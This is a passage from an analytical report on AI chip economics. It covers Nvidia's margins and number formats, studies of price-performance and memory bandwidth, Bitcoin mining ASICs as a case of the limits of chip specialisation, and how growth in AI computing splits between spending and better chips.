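The latest drop in precision also came with slower arithmetic of other kinds. The GB300 has as many transistors as the GB200 and the same 8-bit floating-point speed, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, it is more than ten times slower on 8-bit integers and on the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations use. Nvidia evidently gave up that capacity to make room for faster 4-bit arithmetic. Precision can be halved only twice more, from 4 bits to a single bit.

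Dally himself credits design with even more of the improvement. He divides a 5,000-fold gain in inference speed per chip over 12 years into factors of 32 for number formats, 12.5 for complex instructions, 3 for the manufacturing process, 2 for die size and 2 for sparsity. (Few models fit the sparsity pattern without special preparation, and without that factor the gain is about 2,500-fold.) Manufacturing process and die size together account for only a factor of 6, though the number of transistors rose 29-fold, from 7.1 billion to 208 billion. Many of those transistors went into the tensor cores that Dally counts under instructions. The split between design and manufacturing therefore depends partly on how gains are classified, and the factors in the table above are only one reasonable version of it.

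### Margins

Transistors account for a small part of an accelerator's price. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that the B200, the same GPU as in the GB200, contains $2,900 of HBM and $1,100 of packaging, and that the processor dies make up less than 15% of the production cost. The last figure fits Epoch AI's assumptions of $17,000 per wafer and a yield of about 60%. With 63 dies on a wafer, each good die costs about $450, so the two in a B200 cost about $900. That is about 3% of the GPU's price, which is more than $30,000. If the cost of the dies doubled and Nvidia passed on the whole increase, the price would rise by only about 3%.

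By this estimate, Nvidia keeps about 80% of the chip's price. Its company-wide gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and it forecast 71 to 72% for the following quarter. Nvidia sells most of its chips inside larger systems, which probably have lower margins.

Margins also help explain the jump of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's price-performance figures imply a price of around $37,000 for the GB200, or 1.44 times that of an H100 in 2025, for 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. That makes it 1.76 times better value. Tom's Hardware quotes an analyst's estimate that an H100 costs $3,100 to make. Putting these figures into the three ratios gives:

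- 0.97 for speed per transistor, because the GB200 has 2.6 times as many transistors;
- 1.26 for transistors per dollar of manufacturing cost;
- 1.44 for manufacturing cost as a share of the price.

So at 8 bits, design contributed nothing to this step, and the largest part came from Nvidia keeping a smaller share of the price. The two cost estimates come from different analysts, and either could be well off. But Nvidia sold 2.6 times the transistors for 1.44 times the money, and that comparison doesn't depend on either estimate.

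Lower margins could reduce prices further. If costs stayed the same, a fall in the margin from 75% to 50% would halve the price, a one-time gain equal to 1.7 years of the trend.

Google and Amazon have already avoided most of that margin by designing their own chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gives 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. This overstates the TPU's advantage, because Google did not sell the chip and its listed price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners. At its manufacturing cost of $6,400, a B200 would offer about 6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, compared with 3.6 × 10¹² for the TPU. The TPU's lead therefore comes from the missing margin. Avoiding that margin still saves Google money, less the cost of designing the chip. The saving hardly affects the average, since the v6e and Amazon's Trainium2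 together accounted for only 5% of spending at the end of 2025.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

Older studies found slower improvement. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* followed the cheapest GPUs available at each date and found that the price of 32-bit speed fell by about 17% a year, or tenfold in 12.5 years. The price at release had not fallen at all since 2017. (Miners were buying graphics cards in some of those years, which may have played a part.)

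In 2022, Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the interval was 1.54 to 3.13, so the difference could be chance. It could also reflect researchers with growing budgets moving to better chips. Epoch AI concluded at the time that a doubling time of two years was too optimistic and that about 2.5 years was right.

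In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) followed 102 of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs up to 2025, using launch prices not adjusted for inflation.

| Study | Chips | Speed measured in | Growth per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | cheapest GPUs, 2007–2019 | 32-bit operations | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations | 33% | 2.5 years |
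| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit operations | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit operations | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | bit-operations | 49% | 1.7 years |

Most of the spread comes from the choice of number format. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both perform 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. The GB300 performs about 80 trillion but costs some 60% more than the H100, so a dollar spent on it buys about a quarter less 32-bit computing power. Measuring 32-bit speed suited graphics cards in 2010, but it leaves out nearly everything chip designers have since done for machine learning.

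Even studies of 16-bit speed disagree. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed grew 36% a year, before considering price, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62%. Rahman treats the gains from tensor cores as separate from the trend, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues put ordinary and tensor-core speeds in one series, so the jump between them counts as growth. The combined series better describes what buyers experienced, but a forecast based on it assumes further jumps of that size.

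The prices in these calculations are also less certain than they appear. Resellers charged $30,000 to $40,000 for an H100 at the height of demand in 2023. Epoch AI used $30,000 for 2023 and $26,000 for 2025, and a single price for most other chips. For a buyer who paid $40,000 in 2023, computing power per dollar has since improved by a third more than the trend shows. None of the studies in the table includes the cost of the server around the chip, the network or the electricity.

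All of these figures use peak speed, which real programs don't reach. Training usually runs at 20 to 70% of the peak, according to Epoch AI's 2023 study, depending on the model and on how developers spread it over many chips. If that percentage stayed constant, the growth rate would be unchanged, but it may fall because faster chips are harder to keep supplied with data.

### Memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read from its HBM, has grown much more slowly than speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth grew 23% a year across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, while 16-bit speed grew 62%. Because prices rose as well, bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 8% a year. From the P100 to the GB300, bandwidth rose 11-fold, from 732 gigabytes per second to 8,000, and the price rose 5.5-fold. A dollar therefore buys twice as much bandwidth as it did nine years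 earlier, which is also growth of about 8% a year.

How much this matters depends on how often a program reuses each byte it reads:

achieved speed = the smaller of peak speed and (bandwidth × operations per byte).

To run at peak speed, the P100 had to do about 26 operations for each byte it read from memory, while the GB300 has to do 625 at 8-bit precision. A language model writing a reply for one user reads all its parameters to produce each token and does two operations with each parameter. With 8-bit parameters, that is 2 operations per byte, so a GB300 does 16 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak.

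Operators get around this by serving many users together, so the chip reads each parameter once and applies it to everyone's next token. Each parameter takes two operations per user, so they need more than 300 users at a time to keep the arithmetic units busy. The chip also has to read each conversation's stored data separately, and that data grows with the length of the text, so batching helps less with long conversations. Training is less affected, because the chip can process thousands of tokens at once.

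The computing power a dollar buys has therefore grown fastest for training and slowest for long conversations with few users. Using fewer bits per number narrows the gap, because it reduces the bytes as well as the arithmetic. At 4.5 bits per parameter instead of 16, a GB300 reads about 7 times as many parameters per second per dollar as a P100. That is an increase of 24% a year, about half the headline growth rate.

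Adding bandwidth would be expensive, because HBM is already the largest item in the B200's manufacturing cost. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 and costs about 13% more, but it reads that memory no faster. It is therefore slightly worse value for running a model that already fit in the smaller memory and whose speed is limited by memory bandwidth.

### Energy efficiency

Energy efficiency has kept up better. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimated that the efficiency of the best chips doubles every two years. From the P100 to the GB300, bit-operations per joule improved 36-fold, while maximum power rose from 250 watts to 1,400, about the same proportional increase as in price.

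Much of the recent gain in operations per watt again depends on 4-bit numbers. The GB300 draws up to twice the power of the H100 and does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations, so 8-bit operations per watt improved by about a quarter in three years. Measured in bit-operations, and including the gain from 4-bit numbers, the improvement is 1.9-fold. Electricity is a modest part of the cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a GB300 at full power for four years costs about $3,900 before cooling, less than a tenth of the chip's price. Power matters more to a data centre with a fixed supply. If it replaces its H100s with GB300s, it can power only half as many chips, so its total peak speed on 8-bit models rises by about 25%.

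## How much can specialised chips add when transistors improve slowly?

From the P100 to the GB300, the computing power a dollar buys rose 37-fold, while the number of transistors it buys rose only 2.5-fold. Better design accounts for most of the difference. How long design can keep producing such gains depends on the kind of computing. Bitcoin mining has the longest record, because miners went from ordinary processors to fully specialised chips in four years and have been refining those chips ever since.

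### When a specialised chip pays

A specialised chip is faster at its one job, but it sells in smaller numbers, so each buyer pays a larger share of the design cost. The performance per dollar of general-purpose processors (CPUs) grew by 48% a year in 2000–2004 but only 8% a year in 2008–2013. A specialised chip that starts out twice as fast as a CPU would lose its lead in 21 months at the earlier rate and in nine years at the later one. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, used these rates to calculate how many specialised chips a maker has to sell.

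In their model, a buyer can spend the price of one specialised chip on a series of CPUs instead, each better than the last. If that series lasts T years, the specialised chip is the better buy when it does more computing over the same T years:

speed-up ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT), where r = ln(1 + yearly improvement of CPUs).

Thompson and Spanuth's 2018 working paper gives the costs behind the estimates. Either kind of chip costs $50 to make, and a CPU carries another $50 of fixed costs. The specialised chip has fixed costs of $30 million, spread over N chips. Buyers replace a CPU every four years, so

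T = 4 × (50 + 30,000,000 / N) / 100.

A small production run makes each chip expensive, which lengthens T and gives CPUs more time to catch up. Solving for N gives the break-even volumes.

| Speed-up over a CPU | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10-fold | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

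A market of about 80,000 chips used to justify a specialised design only if the speed-up was 100-fold. Now that CPUs improve more slowly, a 2-fold speed-up is enough.

The results for the smallest volumes are hard to take literally. With 15,000 chips, T comes to 82 years, and nobody keeps a processor that long. If the buyer instead replaces both kinds of chip after four years and can run several CPUs side by side, the specialised chip is the better buy whenever its speed-up exceeds the ratio of its price to a CPU's. That takes 3,000 chips for a 100-fold speed-up and 200,000 for a 2-fold one, however fast CPUs improve. The original argument still seems right about the direction of the effect, since a new design takes up to two years to reach a data centre and then has to stay competitive for several more. But the size of the effect depends heavily on how long buyers keep their chips.

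Rewriting software adds to the fixed cost. At the working paper's estimate of $11 per line, a program of 100,000 lines would cost about $1 million to rewrite for a new kind of chip, and Microsoft Office about $500 million. Users who have already paid to rewrite their software have a reason to stay with specialised chips even if CPUs speed up again.

### The fast lane and the slow lane

Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a "fast lane" of tasks that get their own chips and a "slow lane" of tasks that stay on CPUs. A task suits a specialised chip if it splits into parallel pieces, follows a regular pattern, needs little data from memory per calculation and tolerates imprecise numbers. Neural networks have most of these properties. A typical GPU runs at a third of a CPU's clock speed but does about 100 times as many calculations per cycle, which should make it about 33 times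 as fast on a suitable task. In 2017, Nvidia estimated a speedup of at least 35 times for an image-recognition network.

Databases are an example from the slow lane. An expert told Thompson and Spanuth that a database chip would clearly be useful, but that the calculations suit one badly. Other tasks stay behind because too few people need them, or because the people who do are scattered and can't easily pay for a chip together. (A cloud company can solve that last problem by financing the chip and renting it out.)

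More worryingly, Thompson and Spanuth argued that the slow lane, computing that stays on CPUs, could keep getting slower. When CPUs improve less, people replace their computers less often and the heaviest users move to specialised chips, so CPU sales pay for less of the next node. The cost of a leading-edge factory had been rising 11% a year while the chip market grew 5%. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that on those trends the industry could support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032. They took this as a sign that the trends would have to change, and the market has since grown faster. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia alone took in $115.8 billion, a third of what the entire chip industry earned in 2016. The two lanes have formed, but there is still money for new nodes. CPUs can use the nodes that AI chips help to pay for, although CPU makers also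 have to pay the higher wafer prices.

### From CPUs to mining ASICs

Bitcoin miners moved through four kinds of hardware, and Taylor (2017) recorded their speed and power use. Mining efficiency is usually measured in joules per terahash (J/TH), the energy a machine uses for a trillion attempts at the mining puzzle, so lower is better. The figures below follow from Taylor's hash rates and wattages.

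| Hardware | Miners first used it | Example | Attempts per second | J/TH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | January 2009 | Intel Core i7-990X | 33 million | not stated |
| GPU | September 2010 | AMD 7970 | 675 million | 300,000 |
| FPGA | June 2011 | board with four Xilinx chips | 860 million | 45,000–70,000 |
| ASIC, 130 nm | January 2013 | ASICMiner USB stick | 330 million | 7,600 |
| ASIC, 16 nm | mid-2015 | Bitmain Antminer S9 | 13.5 trillion | 98 |

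(The range for the FPGA board reflects two different power figures in Taylor's article.)

GPUs, with their many parallel arithmetic units, were about 20 times as fast at mining as the best CPUs. An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip whose wiring the user can set after manufacture, so miners could lay out the hash function itself as a circuit. Bitcoin's hash function, SHA-256, mixes 32-bit numbers in 64 rounds of additions, rotations and logical operations. Each round depends on the result of the one before, so a chip cannot work on all the rounds of one attempt at once. But it can have a separate circuit for each round and pass attempts along them as on an assembly line, finishing one every clock cycle. In such a circuit, rotating a number by a fixed amount takes no calculation, only wires that lead to different places. FPGA boards cost nearly twice as much as GPUs for the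 same hash rate, but the savings on electricity made up the difference in a year or two.

The first ASICs used much the same assembly line as the FPGA, but with permanent wiring instead of adjustable wiring. ASICMiner's chip used 40 times less energy per attempt than the AMD GPU, although the GPU was made on a 28-nanometre process and the ASIC on a 130-nanometre one that was about ten years old. The advantage was so large that miners didn't need an expensive process. ASICMiner raised the equivalent of about $160,000 from small investors online. Its rival Butterfly Labs needed about $500,000 for masks, the patterned plates that a foundry uses to print a chip's layers. Both sums are far below the $30 million in Thompson and Spanuth's model.

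Once every serious miner had ASICs, competition shifted to newer nodes. Mining chips went from 130 to 16 nanometres in two and a half years, a change that had taken the rest of the industry more than a decade. For a while, a well-designed chip on an older node could still use less energy per hash than one on a newer node. In 2013, BitFury's 55-nanometre chip used 800 J/TH, while 28-nanometre chips from HashFast and CoinTerra, which both later went out of business, used more than 1,100.

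Taylor's research group expected other kinds of computing to follow the same path. In *ASIC Clouds*, Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues (2016) designed data centres filled with ASICs for a single job. The operator can tune the chips' voltage to minimise the combined cost of electricity and silicon. For mining, video conversion and neural networks, they estimated total costs 100 to 1,000 times lower than with CPUs or GPUs. The matrix units that Nvidia has put into its GPUs since 2017 have removed much of that advantage in neural networks.

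The group's rule of thumb is that an ASIC is likely to save money if the job costs at least twice as much per year as the chip's design and the ASIC at least halves the job's cost. The design then pays for itself within a year. At a development cost of $725 million, the upper estimate for a chip on N2, the job would have to cost about $1.45 billion a year. Few users other than the largest AI companies can meet that condition.

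### Separating design from transistors

Mining ASICs clearly improved a great deal after 2013, but the table above cannot show how much of that was the designers' doing. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, proposed a way to work it out:

specialisation return = total gain / gain expected from the transistors.

A model built from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs estimates how well a chip of a given node, area, clock speed and power should perform, regardless of what it is for. The specialisation return is the actual gain from one chip to another divided by the gain estimated from this model. If a new chip is ten times as fast as an old one and its transistors account for a factor of five, the specialisation return is 2.

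As Bitcoin ASICs went from 130 to 16 nanometres, their hash rate per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for the remaining factor of about 1.7. Design added nothing in the last two years of the data. Switching from CPUs to ASICs had brought a much larger gain, of about 1,000-fold. The best ASICs had about 600,000 times the hash rate per square millimetre of an early CPU, and improvement among ASICs explains a factor of nearly 600.

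Other mature uses look similar. Video-decoding chips became up to 64 times as fast, but the fastest ones had a specialisation return below 1, meaning they got less out of their transistors than the oldest chip in the sample. Over six years, GPUs ran games four to six times as fast, with returns of 0.95 to 1.44 in five tests on three games. The exception was image-recognition networks on FPGAs, where design improved performance up to sixfold within about four years.

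A return near 1 shows that the chips would have improved little if the number of transistors had stayed fixed. Designers still had to work hard to keep 36 times as many transistors as busy as before, but the method attributes the resulting gain to the transistors.

### Why hashing has so little left to improve

Bitcoin's rules fix the calculation exactly, so a chip designer can't save work by approximating the hash or using a different function. Once a chip finishes an attempt every cycle and hardly any of its circuits sit idle, the designer can only make the circuits smaller or run them at a lower voltage, apart from a few mathematical shortcuts. Part of the data stays the same from one attempt to the next, so a miner can process that part once and reuse the result. Another shortcut, ASICBoost, shares some work between attempts and gave a one-time gain of 20%.

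Neural networks give designers much more freedom, because users care about the quality of the answer, not the exact arithmetic. One of the FPGA designs used the Winograd transform, which rearranges the calculations in small image filters so that four outputs of a 3×3 filter take 16 multiplications instead of 36. Designers can also use less precise numbers, and developers can choose models that suit the chips they have.

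Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected this advantage to fade as the field matured. In a blog post for SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects, they describe the paradox that stable, well-understood tasks justify a specialised chip but are also the ones for which designers run out of ideas soonest.

### Mining machines and the predicted wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff use the term "accelerator wall" for the best that specialised chips can do once transistors stop improving, which they assumed would happen at 5 nanometres. For Bitcoin mining, they projected a limit of 24 to 82 billion attempts per joule, or 41 to 12 J/TH. They got the 24 billion figure by assuming that efficiency grows only with the logarithm of what the transistors allow, and the 82 billion figure by assuming that it grows in proportion. The logarithmic assumption generally fitted past efficiency data better.

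Machines soon passed the pessimistic limit. MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware*, a compilation of specifications, lists Bitmain's S17 Pro, made on a 7-nanometre process, at 40 J/TH in April 2019. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Launches S21XP with 13.5 J/TH in Bitcoin Mining Efficiency* (2024) reports that the water-cooled S21XP uses 12 J/TH, which is the optimistic limit. TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Unveils S23 Bitcoin Miner Touting 9.5 J/TH Efficiency* (2025) reports that the company announced a machine a year later that would use less energy than that limit.

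That doesn't refute the projection, because foundries have moved beyond 5 nanometres. A mining chip from the 5-nanometre generation is a fairer test. Bitdeer (2024), a mining company that designs its own hardware, reports 18.1 J/TH for its first chip, which is well inside the projected range. The chip uses a 4-nanometre process, a refinement of the 5-nanometre generation. The complete machine, with its power supply and cooling, needs 20 to 23 J/TH.

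Progress has also slowed in the way the argument would suggest.

| Period | First and last machine | J/TH | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | ASICMiner USB stick, Antminer S9 | 7,600 to 98 | more than fourfold |
| 2016–2020 | Antminer S9, S19 Pro | 98 to 30 | 35% |
| 2020–2024 | S19 Pro, S21 XP Hydro | 30 to 12 | 25% |
| 2024–2026 | S21 XP Hydro, S23 XP Hydro | 12 to 9 | 13% |

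The figure for the newest machine (October 2026) comes from MiningBoard, which rounds to whole joules, so the last rate could be between 10 and 16%. The switch to water cooling makes the third period look slightly better than it otherwise would.

Part of the remaining gain may also come from spending more on silicon. Bitdeer (2025) announced 9.7 J/TH for its third chip, SEAL03, but measured it at low voltage in an "ultra power-saving mode". MiningBoard lists machines of that generation at 13 to 14 J/TH. Miners could run them at a lower voltage too, but would need more machines for the same hash rate.

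Bitdeer then tried to get a large gain from design alone. A circuit normally throws away its electric charge each time it switches. Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines* quotes a company executive who said that a new architecture would use the same charge four to six times and improve efficiency by 75 to 80%. It was also supposed to work on an older node that fewer customers want. Bitdeer's 2024 plan promised machines at 5.5 to 6 J/TH from the end of 2025. Bitdeer (2026) described their launch in April 2026 as fulfilling the plan, but the best of them use 9.45 J/TH, about the same as Bitmain's S23. That is about 58% more energy than the upper end of the promised range. The Fidelity article also says that mining chips have kept mostly the same blueprint since 2014 and that their largest efficiency gains came from the foundry.

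### AI chips and the same prediction

Fuchs and Wentzlaff's projection was too low for neural networks. They put the limit for image-recognition networks on 5-nanometre FPGAs at 86 to 112 billion operations per joule. Nvidia's GB300, made on a version of the 5-nanometre N5 process, has a peak of 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second at 1,400 watts. That is about 3,600 billion per joule, or 32 times the more optimistic limit. Real programs run well below the peak, but even at a fifth of it, the GB300 would reach about six times that limit.

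Some of this is another change of platform, since an FPGA uses energy on its adjustable wiring and a GPU's matrix units do not. But the GB300 is also far better than earlier GPUs. It performs 200 times as many bit-operations per second as the P100 with 13.6 times the transistors, so its specialisation return is at most about 15. Fuchs and Wentzlaff would attribute some of that to faster-switching transistors. Bitcoin ASICs had a return of 1.7 over a much larger improvement in transistors.

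The difference comes largely from chips and models changing together. Four-bit arithmetic is useful only because developers found ways to run models on such coarse numbers, and they had reason to look because the chips would then run faster. Miners cannot adapt their computation to the chips in this way.

### Is the wall only postponed?

There is a good case that the gains from specialised chips are limited, because a designer can make each improvement only once. Matrix instructions have already removed most of the overhead in earlier GPUs, and by Dally's figures, eliminating the rest would raise efficiency by only 27%. Number formats can shrink from 4 bits to 1 at most, which would make operations about four times as fast if models still worked. Together, these two changes would give roughly a fivefold gain. With the number format held at 8 bits, the GB200 is already no faster per transistor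 than the H100.

If developers settled on one kind of model for many years, AI would start to resemble mining. Building that model's structure permanently into a chip's circuits might bring one more large gain. Further gains would then depend on improvements in chip manufacturing, where each transistor now costs more than it did in the previous generation.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff leave open some ways around the limit they predict, including closer integration of chips within a package, new kinds of memory and designing whole systems together. A bigger weakness in the prediction is that it assumes a fixed task. Their method can estimate how many operations a chip will perform per joule, but not how many operations a future model will need for the same answer. The argument has held up well for hashing, where that number cannot change. For AI, the known sources of design gains look too small to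 match the gains of the last nine years, so further progress of that size would have to come from changes to the models themselves.

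## How fast has machine learning's demand for computing grown, and who pays?

Machine learning's use of computing has grown mainly because companies have spent more on chips. The AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 had about 40 times the combined computing power of those sold in the first quarter of 2023. Buyers spent 16 times as much, and better chips account for the remaining factor of 2.5.

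Writers use "AI compute" for several quantities that grow at different rates:

- Training compute is the total number of operations that go into one model, in FLOP.
- Capacity sold is the combined speed of the AI chips that makers sell in a quarter. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the speed of one Nvidia H100.
- The stock is the combined speed of all the chips sold so far, or of those in service.

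A training run occupies part of the stock for a limited time:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × time.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest published estimate of training compute of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data. Running at 40% of their peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about 300,000 H100 chips would have taken three months to train it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Even this run would have needed only about 1.5% of them.

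### Training compute since 2012

The first widely quoted growth rate came from Amodei and Hernandez (2018) at OpenAI, who found in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Training compute rose about 300,000-fold from AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two graphics cards, to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Doubling every two years would have increased it about sixfold.

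Much of that growth was a one-time catch-up, as researchers went from using a couple of graphics cards for a week to using hundreds of specialised chips for several weeks. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If growth had continued at the same pace for five more years, the largest training run would have reached 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2022, about 35 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

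*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 models going back to the 1950s. Until about 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. It then began to double every six months, as researchers took up deep learning (neural networks with many layers). From late 2015, companies also trained a separate group of larger models, which needed 10 to 100 times as much computing as others of their time. Training compute within that group doubled about every 10 months. A single trend line drawn from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero includes the jump from ordinary models to this larger group, which makes growth look faster than it was within either group.

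| Estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | largest runs | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 12× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | milestone models | before 2010 | 20 months | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | milestone models | 2010–2022 | 6 months | 4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 10 months | 2.3× |
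| Our World in Data, 2026 | notable models | since 2010 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Epoch AI, current | frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× |

Epoch AI currently estimates that the computing used for a leading model grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times. Computing power per dollar rises by only 49% a year, so at that rate the cost of computing for a leading model more than triples each year (5/1.49 ≈ 3.4).

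It is unclear whether training compute is still growing that fast. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. GPT-6 Astra took 3,000 times as much six years later, or growth of about 3.6 times a year. But the previous record that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the compute used in the largest known run less than doubled in 14 months.

But developers publish much less than they used to. About half of the notable models in the database have no computing estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic is missing from that list even though it now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, so the true record could well be higher. The fivefold rate describes the years up to about early 2025 reasonably well, but it is a guess after that.

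Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that the database counts every operation equally, regardless of the numbers' precision. An 8-bit run and a 16-bit run with the same number of operations therefore have the same training compute, even though the 8-bit run needs about half as much time on the same chips.

### Chips sold and chips in service

Sales are easier to follow than training runs, because chipmakers report their revenue. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT launched, it had grown about sixfold as Nvidia started selling the H100 in volume. Epoch AI's sales database shows about 32,000 H100s and H200s sold in the last quarter of 2022 and 422,000 a year later.

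Epoch AI earlier reported that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and people still quote that figure. It is higher than the 2.5-fold rate because it includes the surge. A sixfold rise in one year followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth gives a total increase of 6 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 37.5 times, and the cube root of 37.5 is about 3.3.

A slowdown also affects the stock later than it affects sales. Epoch AI estimated that the stock tripled in 2025, while chipmakers added 2.7 times as much computing power as in 2024. If the stock was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it was 6.7 million a year earlier, and chipmakers added 13.3 million in 2025 and 4.9 million in 2024. That leaves 1.7 million at the end of 2023, so the stock grew almost fourfold in 2024. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, the stock will reach about 53 million, 2.7 times its size a year earlier. The stock's growth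 rate gets closer to that of sales each year.

Some of the chips in these totals are not running yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. The totals also include retired chips, but Epoch AI expects this to matter little because recent sales are much larger than older ones.

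Growth may be slowing further, but the change Epoch AI found was not statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin generation by the end of July 2026. Other suppliers have not slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs, which it helps design, doubled from the previous quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. That is about half of what all chipmakers sold in the last quarter of 2025.

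### How much came from spending and how much from better chips?

The computing power sold in a quarter is the amount spent multiplied by the performance per dollar. Epoch AI's price-performance data give the two separately. Total quarterly spending, in 2025 dollars, rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $15.5 billion in the last quarter of that year, $38.5 billion in the last quarter of 2024 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

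| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q4 2023 | 4.1× | 0.98× | 4.0× |
| Q4 2023 to Q4 2024 | 2.5× | 1.44× | 3.6× |
| Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | 1.56× | 1.80× | 2.8× |
| Whole period | 15.9× | 2.5× | 40× |

In 2023, all the growth came from spending. Over the whole period, spending accounted for about three quarters of the growth, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply (ln 15.9 / ln 40 = 0.75). In the last year, better chips contributed more than spending because buyers were switching to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and they will not get an improvement like that every year.

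The 1.80 figure also depends on the number format. A developer who works in 8 bits gains nothing from the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic. For that developer, performance per dollar rose only 1.48-fold in the last year, and the computing power sold rose 2.3-fold. Measured in 8 bits, growth was about 2.6 times a year from early 2024 to the end of 2025, close to the 2.5 that Juniewicz and You found.

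Spending on chips grew by 56% in 2025, much less than in previous years. If spending keeps growing at that rate and performance per dollar rises by its average of 49% a year, the computing power sold will grow 2.3-fold a year. Spending would have to grow by about 68% a year to sustain 2.5-fold growth.

### From training models to running them

Training new models used to be the main reason to buy more chips, but running finished models for customers has become at least as important. Training takes only about three times as many operations per token as use does, so a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has used as much computing in service as in training once it has handled 30 trillion tokens. A million AI agents (programs that work through long tasks by themselves), each writing 50 tokens a second, would produce that many in a week. Chips usually run further below their peak speed when they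 write text than when they train, so the chip time would be equal even sooner.

Developers also do a lot of computing that never appears in a model's training total. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments, trial runs and unreleased models, and only a small part paid for the final training runs of released models.

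Training a model and running it have also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, a model writes many attempts at a problem and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Producing those attempts is mostly ordinary inference, even though it is done for training.

The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than chips' peak speed suggests. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found in November 2026 that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold, while computing capacity at 8 bits had grown only 2.6-fold over the same year. This is a little surprising, because memory bandwidth limits long conversations and its price has fallen slowly. Capacity for agents probably grew faster because operators run them on whole racks of linked chips, which can share a model and its stored conversations more efficiently than separate chips can.

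Demand for computing has apparently grown even faster than capacity. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens was outpacing the capacity to produce them. Rental prices suggest the same. According to Epoch AI, an hour on a GPU cost about 30% more by May 2026 than at the start of the year, although chips normally get cheaper to rent the longer they have been on the market.

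### What AI companies spend

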